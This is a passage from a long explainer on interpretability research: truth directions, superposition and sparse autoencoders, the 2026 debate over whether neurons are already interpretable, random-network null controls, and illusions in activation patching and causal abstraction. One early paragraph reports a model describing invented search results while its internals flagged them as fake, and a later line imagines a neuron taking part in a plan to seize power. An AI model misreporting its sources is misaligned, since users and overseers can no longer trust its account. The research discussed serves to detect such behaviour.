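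(*g* + *p*) · (*g* − *p*) = |*g*|² − |*p*|²,

where the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. If *g* and *p* are equally long, the difference is zero and the probe can only guess. If *p* is longer, the probe gets negated sentences the wrong way round. Training on both kinds of sentence makes it possible to isolate *g*, and Bürger and colleagues found the same structure in several families of models.

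This answers the objection about negation but not the broader one. A direction that works for short factual sentences might still track what most people believe, and it might fail on long conversations or disputed questions. The J-lens results of 2026 do not settle the matter either. While Claude Opus 4.5 was processing fabricated search results, Gurnee and colleagues found "fake", "false" and "fraud" among the top tokens, although the model's reply left out those results and described invented ones. The model may have classified the results as a trick, which is different from tagging each sentence as true or false. As of 2026, there is good evidence for directions that track truth within limited domains, but no one has shown that any direction meets Herrmann and Levinstein's uniformity condition in general.

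### Findings reproduced elsewhere

Truth directions have the broadest support, since different groups have found them in models that anyone can download. Outsiders cannot repeat the experiments on Claude, because Anthropic does not publish its weights. They can test whether the same methods give similar results on other models, but they cannot check the exact percentages Anthropic reports for Claude.

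The two-step inference has independent support from a group, unrelated to the Othello project and cited by Gurnee and colleagues, that decoded the unspoken middle step of such questions and redirected the answers by changing it. Gurnee and colleagues also cite Wendler and colleagues, who found that models' intermediate states aligned with English while the models processed other languages. This agrees with Lindsey and colleagues about the special role of English, but researchers still disagree about how far the shared representations are English rather than language-neutral. Kantamneni and Tegmark's helix supports the general claim that language models add in unusual ways, but not the particular paths in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

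Anthropic has since found planned rhymes again, this time using the J-lens. After the line "The soldier marched into the night", Sonnet 4.5 planned to end the next line with "fight". When Gurnee and colleagues replaced the planned word with "light", the line's ending changed from "coming fight" to "morning light". The use of a different method and a newer model makes the finding more credible, but both results come from the same laboratory.

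In external commentary on the J-space, Neel Nanda, who leads a team at Google DeepMind, replicated some of the findings on a model with public weights. *J-Space*, an article on the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, also reproduces a small example on an open model.

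## Can single neurons or features be read?

Researchers can miss something true about a network if they study it in the wrong units. The first linear probes on Othello-GPT failed to recover the board because they were trained to label pieces as black or white instead of "mine" or "yours". Whether researchers study single neurons or directions can also affect what they find.

Suppose a network represents whether a text mentions cats and whether it mentions cars, each as 1 for yes and 0 for no. One neuron adds the two values, and another subtracts the cars value from the cats value. A text about cats gives the activations (1, 1), a text about cars gives (1, −1), and a text about both gives (2, 0). The first neuron responds equally to cats and cars, and the second is 0 whether the text mentions both or neither. But half the sum of the two activations is 1 if the text mentions cats and 0 otherwise,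 so the neurons together carry information that can't be reliably read from either one alone.

### The cat and car neuron

A well-known polysemantic neuron is in one of the later layers of InceptionV1, an image-recognition model that Google built in 2014. In 2020, Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and colleagues reported that it responded to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. They also described a circuit in which a car detector seemed to feed into neurons for dogs, suggesting that the network stored information about cars across those neurons.

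Such cases led many researchers to accept the superposition hypothesis, that a network stores more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. The post *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* argues that people often confuse superposition with polysemanticity. Polysemanticity is an observation about neurons, and superposition is one possible explanation of it. Both neurons in the example above are polysemantic, but together they represent only two features, so there is no superposition.

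### Five features in two neurons

Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* explains superposition with two neurons that represent five features. One way to do this is to give each feature a direction and space the five directions evenly around a circle. In the table below, each row gives a feature's direction as one number for neuron A and one for neuron B. To read a feature, we multiply each neuron's activation by its number in that feature's row and add the results.

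| Feature | Neuron A | Neuron B | Reading for a text about a dog | Reading for a text about a dog and a heart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.19 |
| Apple | 0.31 | 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| Heart | −0.81 | 0.59 | −0.81 | 0.19 |
| Ship | −0.81 | −0.59 | −0.81 | −0.50 |
| Rain | 0.31 | −0.95 | 0.31 | −0.50 |

A text about a dog produces the activations (1, 0). If later neurons respond only to readings above 0.5, they detect only "dog", and the same threshold isolates each of the other features when it occurs alone. A text about a dog and a heart produces the sum of their directions, (0.19, 0.59), and the only reading above 0.5 is then the one for "apple".

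How much this matters depends on how often features occur together. If each of the five occurs independently in 1% of texts, only about one text in a thousand contains more than one of them, so the network gains three extra features and rarely makes a mistake. If each occurs in half of all texts, about four texts in five contain more than one, and the scheme is useless.

Neuron A has a positive activation for dogs, apples and rain, which have nothing in common. The scheme would work equally well if we rearranged the five features around the circle. If real networks are like this, we can learn very little about what a neuron is for from what activates it, and we have to separate the features before we can study them.

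### Separating features with a sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder tries to do this with a large dictionary of directions. For a list of activations *x*, it computes

*f* = ReLU(*W*₁*x* + *b*₁)

*x̂* = *W*₂*f* + *b*₂,

where *f* lists how active each feature is, *W*₂ contains the direction of each feature, and *x̂* is the reconstruction of *x*. The list *f* is usually much longer than *x*, but most of its entries should be zero. In a common version, training minimises

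|*x* − *x̂*|² + *λ*(*f*₁ + *f*₂ + …).

The first term measures the error of the reconstruction, and the second charges a price *λ* for every unit of feature activity.

In the two-neuron example, an autoencoder whose dictionary contains all five directions could reconstruct the activations (0.31, 0.95) exactly, either as "apple" with an activity of 1 or as "dog" and "heart" with an activity of 1.62 each. With a penalty of 0.1 per unit of activity, the total penalty is 0.1 for the first reconstruction and about 0.32 for the second, so training favours "apple". This is the right choice if features are rare, but if the text was about a dog and a heart, the autoencoder identifies the wrong feature. Because the method assumes that few features occur at once, its success in finding short descriptions cannot by itself confirm that assumption.

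In 2023, Anthropic researchers applied the method to a language model with a single layer. A year later they reported finding millions of features in one layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. Exame's *Uma nova teoria pode ajudar a decifrar o ‘pensamento’ da IA* (2026) describes the best-known test, in which the researchers amplified a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge and the model began mentioning the bridge in unrelated answers. This shows that the feature can affect what the model produces. Anthropic acknowledged at the time that a map of representations does not explain all of a model's computations.

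The training formula leaves part of the activations unexplained. If the true activity of the "apple" feature is 1 and the sparsity penalty is 0.1 per unit of activity, the total loss is lowest when the autoencoder outputs 0.95, because going higher would add more penalty than it removes in error. A feature with a true activity below 0.05 disappears. Later versions such as JumpReLU reduce this shrinkage, but they still trade accuracy against sparsity, and whatever the dictionary misses stays in the remainder.

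The features an autoencoder finds also depend on the size of its dictionary. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* compares the number of features to a "knob" for adjusting the resolution. A small dictionary might have one entry for cars, while a larger one has separate entries for sports cars, taxis and car parks. Even two autoencoders of the same size learn partly different features if they start from different random weights. We can test whether a given feature predicts and changes the model's behaviour, but the claim that a dictionary lists the network's own features is hard to defend. Autoencoders also find features in untrained networks, and simpler tools sometimes do the same job.

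### The case against superposition

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay Goodfire published on 15 October 2026, Cammarata argues that he and his colleagues misinterpreted their own evidence. His working hypothesis is that most neurons can be read as they are, so researchers can study them directly without first training a second network to separate features.

He re-examined the pictures that activate the cat and car neuron and suggested that they share a V shape, which appears in the pointed face of a cat and in the front of a car seen at an angle. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, the neuron also responds to pool tables, but not to the face of a dobermann or the shell of a snail. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* adds that it responds to the nose of a bullet train and that round shapes inhibit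 it.

The pool table is the most informative of these cases, since a neuron that merely combined cats with cars should not respond to one. However, with some ingenuity we can find a common property in almost any collection of pictures. A more convincing test would be to predict the neuron's response to new pictures chosen in advance, such as a plain drawing of a V and a cat in a pose that hides the V. Cammarata originally wrote that this was "not a cat and car neuron", but he clarified in a revision of 30 October that it does detect cats and cars, with the V shape as their common feature.

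The explanation is plausible. A reader's comment on *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* had suggested that a model's concepts might be simple but unfamiliar to humans. For instance, someone who knows little thermodynamics might look at a direction that tracks entropy and see only a jumble. Cammarata likewise calls polysemanticity "often more a claim about the observer than the neuron". This fits Humphreys's definition of opacity, which is also relative to a person.

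Cammarata also rejects the car circuit as evidence of superposition. Superposition requires something later in the network to recover the stored feature, as the readings in the two-neuron example do. He found that nothing in InceptionV1 recovers a car feature from the dog neurons that supposedly store it, and he knows of no other published circuit that stores a feature across neurons and later recovers it.

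His strongest evidence comes from retraining InceptionV1. In the original network, almost none of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. He retrained it at the same size and on the same data, but with later design improvements meant to help deep layers learn, and judged 99–100% of the neurons in that layer to be easily interpretable. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smaller networks covered broader categories, such as all cars rather than particular kinds of car. If a lack of neurons caused the mixing, the smaller networks should have mixed more unrelated things instead.

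This counts against superposition as an explanation of InceptionV1. The implications for language models are less clear, since they may need far more features than a network that sorts pictures into a thousand categories. Cammarata was also judging his own hypothesis when he decided which neurons were interpretable.

### Recursive generalization

Cammarata attributes most of the remaining polysemanticity to what he calls recursive generalization. During training, a neuron comes to detect things related to what it already detects, and then things related to those. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who looked only at the trained neuron could easily conclude that it combines unrelated things.

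He traces the idea to a 2021 project on CLIP, a system that connects pictures with text. OpenAI's *Multimodal neurons in artificial neural networks* describes a neuron that responds to a picture of a spider, the written word "spider" and the comic-book character Spider-Man. In a more recent language model, Cammarata found a neuron that responded mostly to "pr" but also to apparently random strings from web addresses. When he decoded the strings, he found "pr" words in them.

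Under the superposition hypothesis, a neuron can respond to any group of things that rarely occur together. Under the recursive generalization hypothesis, the things should be similar, and the neuron should start responding to them one after another during training. Researchers can test this prediction on copies of a network saved at different stages of training. Such a test gives better evidence than an explanation based only on the finished neuron, because a chain of associations can connect almost any two things.

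### What the percentages count

Cammarata's essay describes a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, a language model with public weights. He estimated that about 90% of neuron poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood.

A pole is one side of a neuron's range, either positive or negative. Neurons in many recent language models multiply two weighted sums, one of which acts as a gate. When the gate is open, the activation can be strongly positive or strongly negative, and the two poles can respond to different things. If ten neurons respond to ships with positive activations and to contracts with negative ones, all twenty poles respond to only one thing each, but none of the ten neurons does. Counting poles is reasonable because later parts of the network can distinguish positive from negative activations, but it gives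 a higher score than counting neurons would.

Cammarata also returned to GPT-2 XL, an older model on which he had worked at OpenAI. The table compares his figures.

| Year | Model | What he counted | Criterion | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | GPT-2 XL | All 307,200 neurons | A written description predicts the activations well enough | 1.7% |
| 2026 | GPT-2 XL | A random sample of 500 neurons | One main meaning | About 70% |
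| 2026 | Qwen3-32B | Neuron poles | One main job | About 90% |

The difference between the first two rows is too large to be chance, since a sample of 500 gives a margin of error of about four percentage points. Both rows concern neurons from the same model, but the tools and the criterion changed. In 2023, one language model wrote a description of each neuron, and a simulation based on that description had to match the neuron's activations. A neuron with one clear meaning could fail because the description was poor or did not cover weak activations. The last row also uses a different model and a different kind of unit.

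The blogger thezvi also argued, in *I Can See Everything*, that the rise from 1.7% to 90% was not "apples-to-apples". Researchers could find out how much of the rise is real progress by applying the 2023 test to descriptions written with today's tools.

Cammarata says that the share depends on the chosen thresholds. A neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to stories about other voyages and to steam engines, so it has one function if we count only strong activations and several related functions if we include weak ones. Automatic tools can also exaggerate the mixture. One tool considered only the preceding text, so it missed that some of this neuron's apparently unrelated activations came just before the word "boat". In small samples that he examined more closely, Cammarata found that about 97% of the strong activations were not arbitrary mixtures. He regards all these scores as a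 rough guide.

### Replies to the essay

Some of the most enthusiastic reactions came from OpenAI employees, one of whom wrote that the essay might be remembered as a major moment in scientific history. Many specialists were less enthusiastic. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* quotes Neel Nanda calling the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". Nanda thought Cammarata was too loose about what counts as a single meaning, and several of the examples still looked polysemantic to him. Leo Gao, known for his work on large sparse autoencoders, was among those who considered the essay merely fine, according to a social media post that thezvi quotes.

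Chris Potts of Stanford University told MIT Technology Review that the essay is little more than a hunch and leaves the underlying problems as hard as before, according to a summary in *Media Monitor* (2026). The summary also cites Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, who wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models. *The Beauty of Something Grown*, a favourable piece from Hyperdimensional, also allows that Cammarata "may well not be right".

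The complaint about loose definitions seems fair. If "one main job" can include any group of things that a sympathetic observer finds related, a high percentage is almost guaranteed. A stricter criterion would require that the label let someone predict the activations without having seen them.

### The companion paper

The technical paper that Cammarata had promised, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), appeared on 10 November 2026. Cammarata is one of its five authors. It examines Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model that uses only some of its blocks of neurons for each token. Its criteria are more exact, but it does not confirm the figures for Qwen3-32B because it studies a different model.

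Tigges and colleagues first tested how many activations matter. When they set the weakest 92.2% of activations in these blocks to zero during each run, the model's loss (the prediction error that training minimises) rose by 2.9%. Most of a neuron's influence therefore comes from its strong activations, which are the easiest to describe. But the loss is an average, so a small rise can hide large errors on a few unusual texts, where the weak activations might matter more.

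Arora, Wu and colleagues had already reported in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) that neurons are as sparse a set of units as autoencoder features, and had used neurons to trace circuits. This work from outside Goodfire supports the company's case. But sparsity only means that few units are needed at a time, and each of those units could still be hard to understand.

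Tigges and colleagues studied what neurons do by tracing which earlier neurons drive each one and which later neurons use its output, then grouping the results into modes. Most neurons had a single mode or one that was far more important than the rest. A neuron for Colorado, for example, has a rare second mode for tornadoes. Tigges and colleagues concede that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic, so their results do not support the boldest reading of the essay.

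AI agents then wrote descriptions of the neurons, and the researchers tested these descriptions in three ways. In one test, another model used a description to tell passages that activate the neuron from random text, with 95% accuracy. This test is fairly easy because random text is seldom about anything similar. A description that says "Colorado" should also be tested on passages about similar topics, such as Utah.

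For the second test, the researchers replaced a neuron's strong activations with values simulated from its description. On average, the simulated values undid 73% of the loss increase that the best possible replacement could undo. For example, if deleting a neuron raised the loss by 0.10 and the best replacement could undo 0.08 of that, the simulated values would undo about 0.06. The third test was to write new text from the description, and this text activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of ten billion tokens. The last two tests are much harder to pass with a vague label, and they partly answer Nanda's complaint.

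### What a neuron responds to and what it does

A label such as "V shape" or "Colorado" describes what activates a neuron, but not what the activation does to the rest of the network. An active neuron in a language model multiplies a fixed list of numbers by its activation and adds the result to the activations that later layers receive. Two neurons could respond to the same texts but add opposite lists.

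Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, written for an Anthropic research programme, examined what neurons add, using the J-lens to read the lists as words. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active for a question about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and for one about the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases it promotes the word "John". Judged by its inputs alone, the neuron would seem to mix unrelated subjects arbitrarily, and an automatic description of those inputs did not mention "John".

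Shone and Dunlap found that neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. They also found that changing a model's answer to a factual question usually required changing many neurons, most of them related to that fact. The John neuron thus has a single role in a sense that the older studies could not detect. The J-lens's restriction to single tokens applies here too, so the readings may miss other contributions. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap report that adding such neurons' output lists steers models about as well as trained methods do, which is further evidence that the readings carry information about the neurons' effects.

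Even a correct account of what activates a neuron and what the neuron affects does not explain the network. thezvi quotes Cammarata's description of a neuron for the sense of righteousness someone feels when a bargain works better than the expensive alternative. The label is specific, but the same activation might help a model continue a product review, judge a customer's mood or choose a flattering reply. Hindustan Times reports Nanda's worry that a complete picture will be hard to guarantee. A neuron for pointed objects might take part in a plan to seize power when it is active together with a neuron for socks, and a list of labels would not reveal this. The difference between labeling neurons and understanding the network also helps explain how Hilton's 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% can both sound reasonable to the people who give them.

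Even if every neuron had exactly one meaning, the neurons' contributions to the network would still overlap. GPT-2 XL has 307,200 neurons, and they all add to lists of only 1,600 numbers that the layers pass along. At most 1,600 directions in such a list can be perpendicular to each other, so contributions from different neurons must overlap. Cammarata's evidence concerns the neurons themselves, and interpreting these shared lists may require other units.

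Dan Balsam, Goodfire's chief technology officer, expects no single tool to suffice. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, he considers neuron blocks already fairly tractable but favours other methods for attention and for the shared lists. He also reports that a vision model can represent a rabbit across several dimensions, with the ears in one place and the face in another. A search for one direction per concept would split such a feature or find only part of it.

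Anthropic's interpretability team, which did much to popularise sparse autoencoders, no longer mainly aims to decompose models completely. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, attributes the change largely to the need to detect and explain misbehaviour in current models. The team now also studies models at other levels of abstraction, which it can do without first deciding whether neurons or learned features are the right parts.

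## Could the methods find structure that is not there?

Probes, sparse autoencoders and interventions can all give convincing results on networks that contain nothing like what the researcher describes. The simplest safeguard is a null control, which means running the same analysis where there is nothing to find, such as on an untrained network. If the results there are similar, the result on the trained network is poor evidence that the network has learned anything.

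### Features in random networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran this control on sparse autoencoders. They used Pythia, a family of language models with public weights, in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For each size, they trained autoencoders on the activations of the trained model and of several random versions of it. One random version was the model before training. In another, they replaced every weight with random numbers of the same mean and variance. A third was the same except that it kept the embeddings, the fixed lists of numbers with which tokens enter the network. They also included a version that ought to fail, which had the trained weights but received fresh random noise in place of each token's embedding, so the word "small" had a different embedding each time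 it occurred.

A language model then wrote descriptions for a sample of 100 features from each autoencoder. To score a description, the researchers marked tokens in various passages, and a language model used the description to pick out the marked tokens that had activated the feature.

| Version of the model | Description scores | Spread of a feature over different tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | Well above chance | Grows in later layers |
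| Random weights | Similar to the trained model in many settings | Small, with no growth in later layers |
| Trained weights, noise in place of tokens | Near chance | Large throughout |

The scores separated trained from random versions better in the smallest models than in the largest. Measures of how well the autoencoder reconstructs the activations did not clearly separate them either. The entropy in the last column did separate them. It measures how many different tokens share a feature's activation. A feature that is active only on "trainers" has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that is equally active on eight different tokens has 3 bits. The random models mostly yielded features for one or a few tokens, such as "papers", "small" or "tasks". Only the trained models yielded features that were active on many different tokens and still fit their descriptions.

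A random network can have features for single words. The word "papers", for example, enters as the same list of numbers each time, and random layers turn this list into another one that is just as consistent. If the input is *x* = *Dz*, where *z* lists which features are present and *D* contains their directions, then multiplying by random weights *W* gives *Wx* = (*WD*)*z*, which has the same features in different directions. In toy experiments, random networks with ReLU neurons also seemed to make their inputs sparser. Heap and colleagues left open whether their results come from this added sparsity or from features preserved from the input. In either case, the autoencoder has found real structure that comes from the text, not from training.

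The written descriptions could be much less accurate. In one random network, a feature was most active on the token "Stark", in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". The language model described the feature as responding to nouns for people or entities that possess or have authority over something. Someone who read only that description would have concluded that the random network represented a concept of authority.

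Heap and colleagues' result counts against using a high average score as proof that an autoencoder has recovered what a model learned. They don't conclude that autoencoders find nothing of interest in trained models. They note that Anthropic's early work on one-layer models found a clear difference in scores between trained and random networks, and that another group found one for models of chess games.

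### The dead salmon

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found places in the salmon's brain whose signal predicted what was in the photographs.

The researchers had deliberately left out a correction for multiple comparisons. The analysis of a brain scan tests thousands of small volumes separately. If each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, 10,000 tests on a dead fish will produce about 500 "active" volumes. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which here lowers it from 0.05 to 0.000005 and keeps the chance of even one false alarm at about 5%.

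*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a position paper by Maxime Méloux and colleagues, argues that interpretability has the same problem and some deeper ones. The paper reproduces the effect in BERT, a language model from 2018. When a version of BERT with random weights was given 300 sentences from film reviews, some patterns in its activations correlated with whether the review was positive. A correction for multiple comparisons would remove these correlations, but not the paper's second finding, that a probe on the random network's activations predicted sentiment better than chance.

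The remedy is to compare the trained network with many random ones. If *B* is the number of random networks and *k* of them score at least as well as the trained one, then

*p* = (1 + *k*) / (1 + *B*).

If 3 out of 100 random networks match the trained one, *p* is 4/101, or about 0.04, which is just below the usual significance threshold of 0.05. Twenty random networks can be enough, since *p* is 1/21, or about 0.048, if none matches. Researchers don't have to retrain a large model for this, and some null controls need only a single run.

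Méloux and colleagues applied the test to three kinds of probe. For sentiment, every layer of the trained BERT easily beat guessing, but none did significantly better than the 100 random networks. The later layers did show an upward trend. For parts of speech, only the middle layers did significantly better than the random networks. The third probe used a small Pythia model to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names. The embeddings alone accounted for about 45% of the variation in the coordinates. Random layers reduced this to about 38%, while the trained layers did somewhat better. By the end of the network, the difference was far too large to be due to chance.

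The first result matters for the review model because a researcher could find a sentiment direction even in a random network that has learned nothing. This is probably because words such as "awful" and "delightful" predict the label, and a random network preserves information about which words occurred. Both networks would therefore contain information about sentiment, but the probe's accuracy would not show that training had put it there or that the model computes sentiment.

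*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* answers the objection that better methods will solve such problems one by one. It argues that many of the proposed fixes, such as random baselines and limits on a probe's capacity, are already statistical remedies, and that researchers would apply them more consistently if they recognised them as such. The paper exempts exploratory work, which is meant to suggest hypotheses rather than test them. This exemption seems right, but readers then need to know whether a study is exploratory.

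Saliency maps are meant to highlight the parts of a picture that mattered most to a network's classification. In 2018, Julius Adebayo and colleagues randomised the network's weights and found that some popular kinds of saliency map still looked plausible. A highlight that traces the outline of a bird looks convincing, but if it also appears with random weights, it does not tell us how the trained network recognised the bird.

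Three years later, Bolukbasi and colleagues examined single neurons in BERT by collecting the sentences that activated them most. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) recount in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that a neuron's apparent meaning could change with the collection of texts. Here the network was trained and the activations were real, but the researchers saw only each neuron's strongest activations in one kind of text. Before relying on a neuron's label, researchers should therefore check that it predicts the neuron's activations in a second collection.

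### Patching that opens an unused path

Interventions can mislead too, although they seem safer than probes because they change what the network does. To patch a single direction, researchers must first find it, and they often let an optimisation procedure search for one that changes the output as desired. Makelov and colleagues showed that such a search can create a mechanism the network does not ordinarily use.

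Suppose one block of the review model has two activations. The first is 2 for positive reviews and −2 for negative ones, but no later part of the network uses it. The second is 0 for every ordinary review, and later layers add it to the model's score. The rest of the network contributes 1 to the score for a positive review and −1 for a negative one, and the label depends on whether the total is above zero. The block therefore does not affect the labels of ordinary reviews.

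We now run a negative review and patch in values from a positive one. If *v* is the direction and *p* is the value along it, the new activations are

*x*′ = *x* + (*p*₊ − *p*₋)*v*,

where *p*₊ comes from the positive review and *p*₋ from the negative one. For the diagonal direction (0.71, 0.71), these values are about 1.41 and −1.41. The difference is 2.83, and multiplying it by the direction gives a change of (2, 2).

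| What we patch | Activations of the negative review | Total score | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (−2, 0) | −1 | Negative |
| The first activation, direction (1, 0) | (2, 0) | −1 | Negative |
| The second activation, direction (0, 1) | (−2, 0) | −1 | Negative |
| The diagonal direction (0.71, 0.71) | (0, 2) | 1 | Positive |
| The whole block | (2, 0) | −1 | Negative |

Only patching along the diagonal direction changes the label. The two reviews differ along this direction because of the first activation, and changes along it can affect the score because of the second. The patch pushes the second activation to 2, a value no ordinary review produces.

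Makelov and colleagues found this illusion in a language model completing sentences like "After Ann and Tom had lunch, Tom gave the bill to". The right answer is "Ann", and the model can find it by keeping track of where each name occurred. An optimised direction in one neuron block seemed to carry this information, although an earlier analysis had found that the block contributed almost nothing to the task. They argue that the illusion is likely to be common, because a neuron block often has four times as many neurons as there are numbers in the list it adds to. In such a block, at least three quarters of the independent directions have no effect on the output and can serve as the first ingredient.

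The same mechanism may explain why researchers can change a model's answer to a factual question by altering the weights of one layer, even when the fact does not seem to be stored in that layer. The edit may open an unused path, in which case its success does not show where the fact was stored.

Makelov and colleagues don't reject patching. For the task with the names, they also found a direction in the lists of numbers passed between layers, where this illusion is less likely, and confirmed its role with further experiments.

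Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues, who had developed methods of this kind, published a reply in 2024. According to Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, one of their arguments was that the explanations still allow researchers to predict and control what the model does. This is true in the example, where researchers can use the diagonal direction to make the model call a bad review positive. But people who say that the model represents sentiment in this direction usually mean that the model relies on it to label reviews, and that is false here.

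Another, more principled defence of the diagonal direction is to describe the block as containing two sentiment directions, (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71), whose effects normally cancel out. The arithmetic permits this description, but Makelov and colleagues find it implausible because, by the same reasoning, nearly every block between two parts that exchange some information would contain such a pair.

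Patching the whole block exposes the illusion here, but it can also miss parts that matter. Networks often have backup components that become active when another part fails, so replacing or deleting an important part may change nothing. A lack of effect is therefore weak evidence that the part is unimportant.

### Thousands of explanations for one small network

Backup components also allow several explanations to pass the same test. To find out how many, Méloux and colleagues studied networks small enough to check nearly everything. Their first network has two layers of three neurons and one output. It computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1 and 0 otherwise.

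The researchers searched in two ways. In the first, they started from the network, ran every possible circuit on its own, and found 85 that gave the right answers. They then tried to interpret each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate, such as AND ("both inputs are 1"), and counted the combinations of gates that fit the activations. There were an average of about 536 per circuit, or 45,543 in total.

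They also started from two algorithms for XOR and searched the network for places where each might be carried out. To test a placement, they replaced a neuron's activation with its value for another input, did the same to the corresponding step of the algorithm, and checked whether the two outputs agreed. The rate of agreement is called interchange intervention accuracy. Both algorithms achieved perfect accuracy, in 159 different placements altogether.

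As the layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to about 910,000 when the search started from the network, and from 8 to about 3,700 when it started from algorithms. No network had exactly one interpreted circuit. Training a network to compute several logic gates at once reduced the number, up to four gates, perhaps because a network that computes more has less room for alternatives. On a more realistic task, telling handwritten zeros from ones, Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 working circuits in the last few layers of a network.

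These numbers make the disagreement look larger than it is. Adding an idle part to a working circuit gives another working circuit, so many of the 85 may overlap heavily. Some of the rival interpretations are also closer than they seem. In one circuit from another XOR network, 24 interpretations passed. In half of them, a certain neuron represents "at most one input is 1", and in the other half it represents "neither input is 1". Its activation is below −0.003 if both inputs are 1, between −0.003 and 0.321 if one is, and above 0.321 if neither is. Both interpretations fit because we can set the cutoff at either number. Saying that the activation falls as the number of ones rises is more informative than either interpretation and compatible with both. So at least some of the multiple interpretations come from forcing a graded activation into a yes-or-no category.

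Other rival explanations make different predictions, so a further experiment can decide between them. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a simple example. A network has an input *X*, which is 0 or 1, and two internal parts, *A* and *B*, that both copy it. The output is 1 if at least one of the parts is 1. *A* alone, *B* alone, and both together all reproduce the output, so this test cannot identify the right circuit. Preferring the simplest explanation does not help, because *A* and *B* are equally simple and the preference would exclude the right answer, which is both together.

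Suppose *X* is 0 and we set *A* to 1. The network's output changes to 1. If *B* alone determined the output, it would have stayed at 0, so this experiment refutes that explanation. Setting *B* to 1 instead refutes the claim that *A* alone determines the output, leaving only the circuit with both parts. In a large network, nobody knows in advance which interventions will distinguish between the competing explanations. Until someone finds them, we can claim only that at least one of the two parts must carry the input, since all the surviving explanations agree on that.

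### Matching any network to any algorithm

In these small networks, researchers assigned each step of an algorithm to particular neurons. Since information may be spread over many neurons, researchers often use a mapping that recombines a layer's activations into a new list, in which some entries stand for steps of the algorithm. They change those entries, convert the list back into activations and let the network continue. In this approach, called causal abstraction, they conclude that the network implements the algorithm if the outputs always change as the algorithm would require.

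Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under fairly weak assumptions, a mapping of unlimited complexity can match any network to any algorithm. Such a match therefore does not show that the network implements the algorithm. The assumptions include that different inputs produce different activations and that suitable activations can produce every output.

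These assumptions suggest how this is possible. If the activations identify the input, a powerful enough mapping can itself calculate every step of the algorithm. When we change a step, the mapping can calculate the new output and find activations that produce it. Similarly, if a cipher lets us choose a new key for every letter, we can decode a shopping list into any sentence of the same length, but the sentence comes from the key.

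Sutter and colleagues also tested this in practice, and reached 100% interchange accuracy on the task with the names using language models with random weights. They could also match the task's algorithm to the smallest Pythia models, which cannot do the task. An intervention experiment can thus have a perfect score without showing how a network works, just as a probe can have high accuracy because the probe itself has learned the task.

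The proof does not apply to linear mappings, which only use weighted sums of the activations. Most published work uses linear mappings, so the theorem does not refute it. But using only linear mappings assumes that networks encode information linearly, and there is evidence that they encode some of it in other ways. Sutter and colleagues cite, for example, the helix that language models seem to use for numbers. Linear mappings may miss such structure, but if we allow any mapping, we will always find what we are looking for. They call this the non-linear representation dilemma and know of no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow.

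Their own results suggest a partial solution. As training went on, simpler mappings were enough for perfect accuracy, which is a measurable difference between a network that has learned a task and one that has not. Researchers could therefore fix the complexity of the mapping in advance and report how much better it does on the trained network than on random ones. A mapping that does equally well on random weights would then no longer count as a discovery, though researchers still would not know which level of complexity is right.

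### Underdetermination in science

Philosophers of science have long discussed underdetermination, in which the evidence fits several theories. Méloux and colleagues give the example of classical mechanics, which physicists can express using Lagrange's formulation or Hamilton's. Hamilton's tracks positions and momenta from one moment to the next, while Lagrange's can be stated as a condition on a whole path. The two formulations describe the world differently but predict the same orbit for a planet.

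We can still make meaningful claims about planets, because the two formulations agree on where Mars will be next year and an observation could prove them both wrong. Similarly, if a thousand circuits in a network pass every test, we don't know which of them to call the mechanism, but we do know whatever they have in common, and we know that the circuits that failed are wrong.

Researchers who study networks also have an advantage over most scientists, because they can set any activation to any value and build as many random networks for comparison as they like. Two explanations that have passed the same tests may predict different results for a new input. For example, the review model's direction might track positive sentiment or only approving words. We could test this with the review "Anyone who calls this a delightful triumph can't have seen it". If the direction's value is high and the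 model still labels the review negative, the direction probably tracks approving words. Researchers should choose such inputs before looking at the activations, because it is easy to adjust an explanation afterwards.

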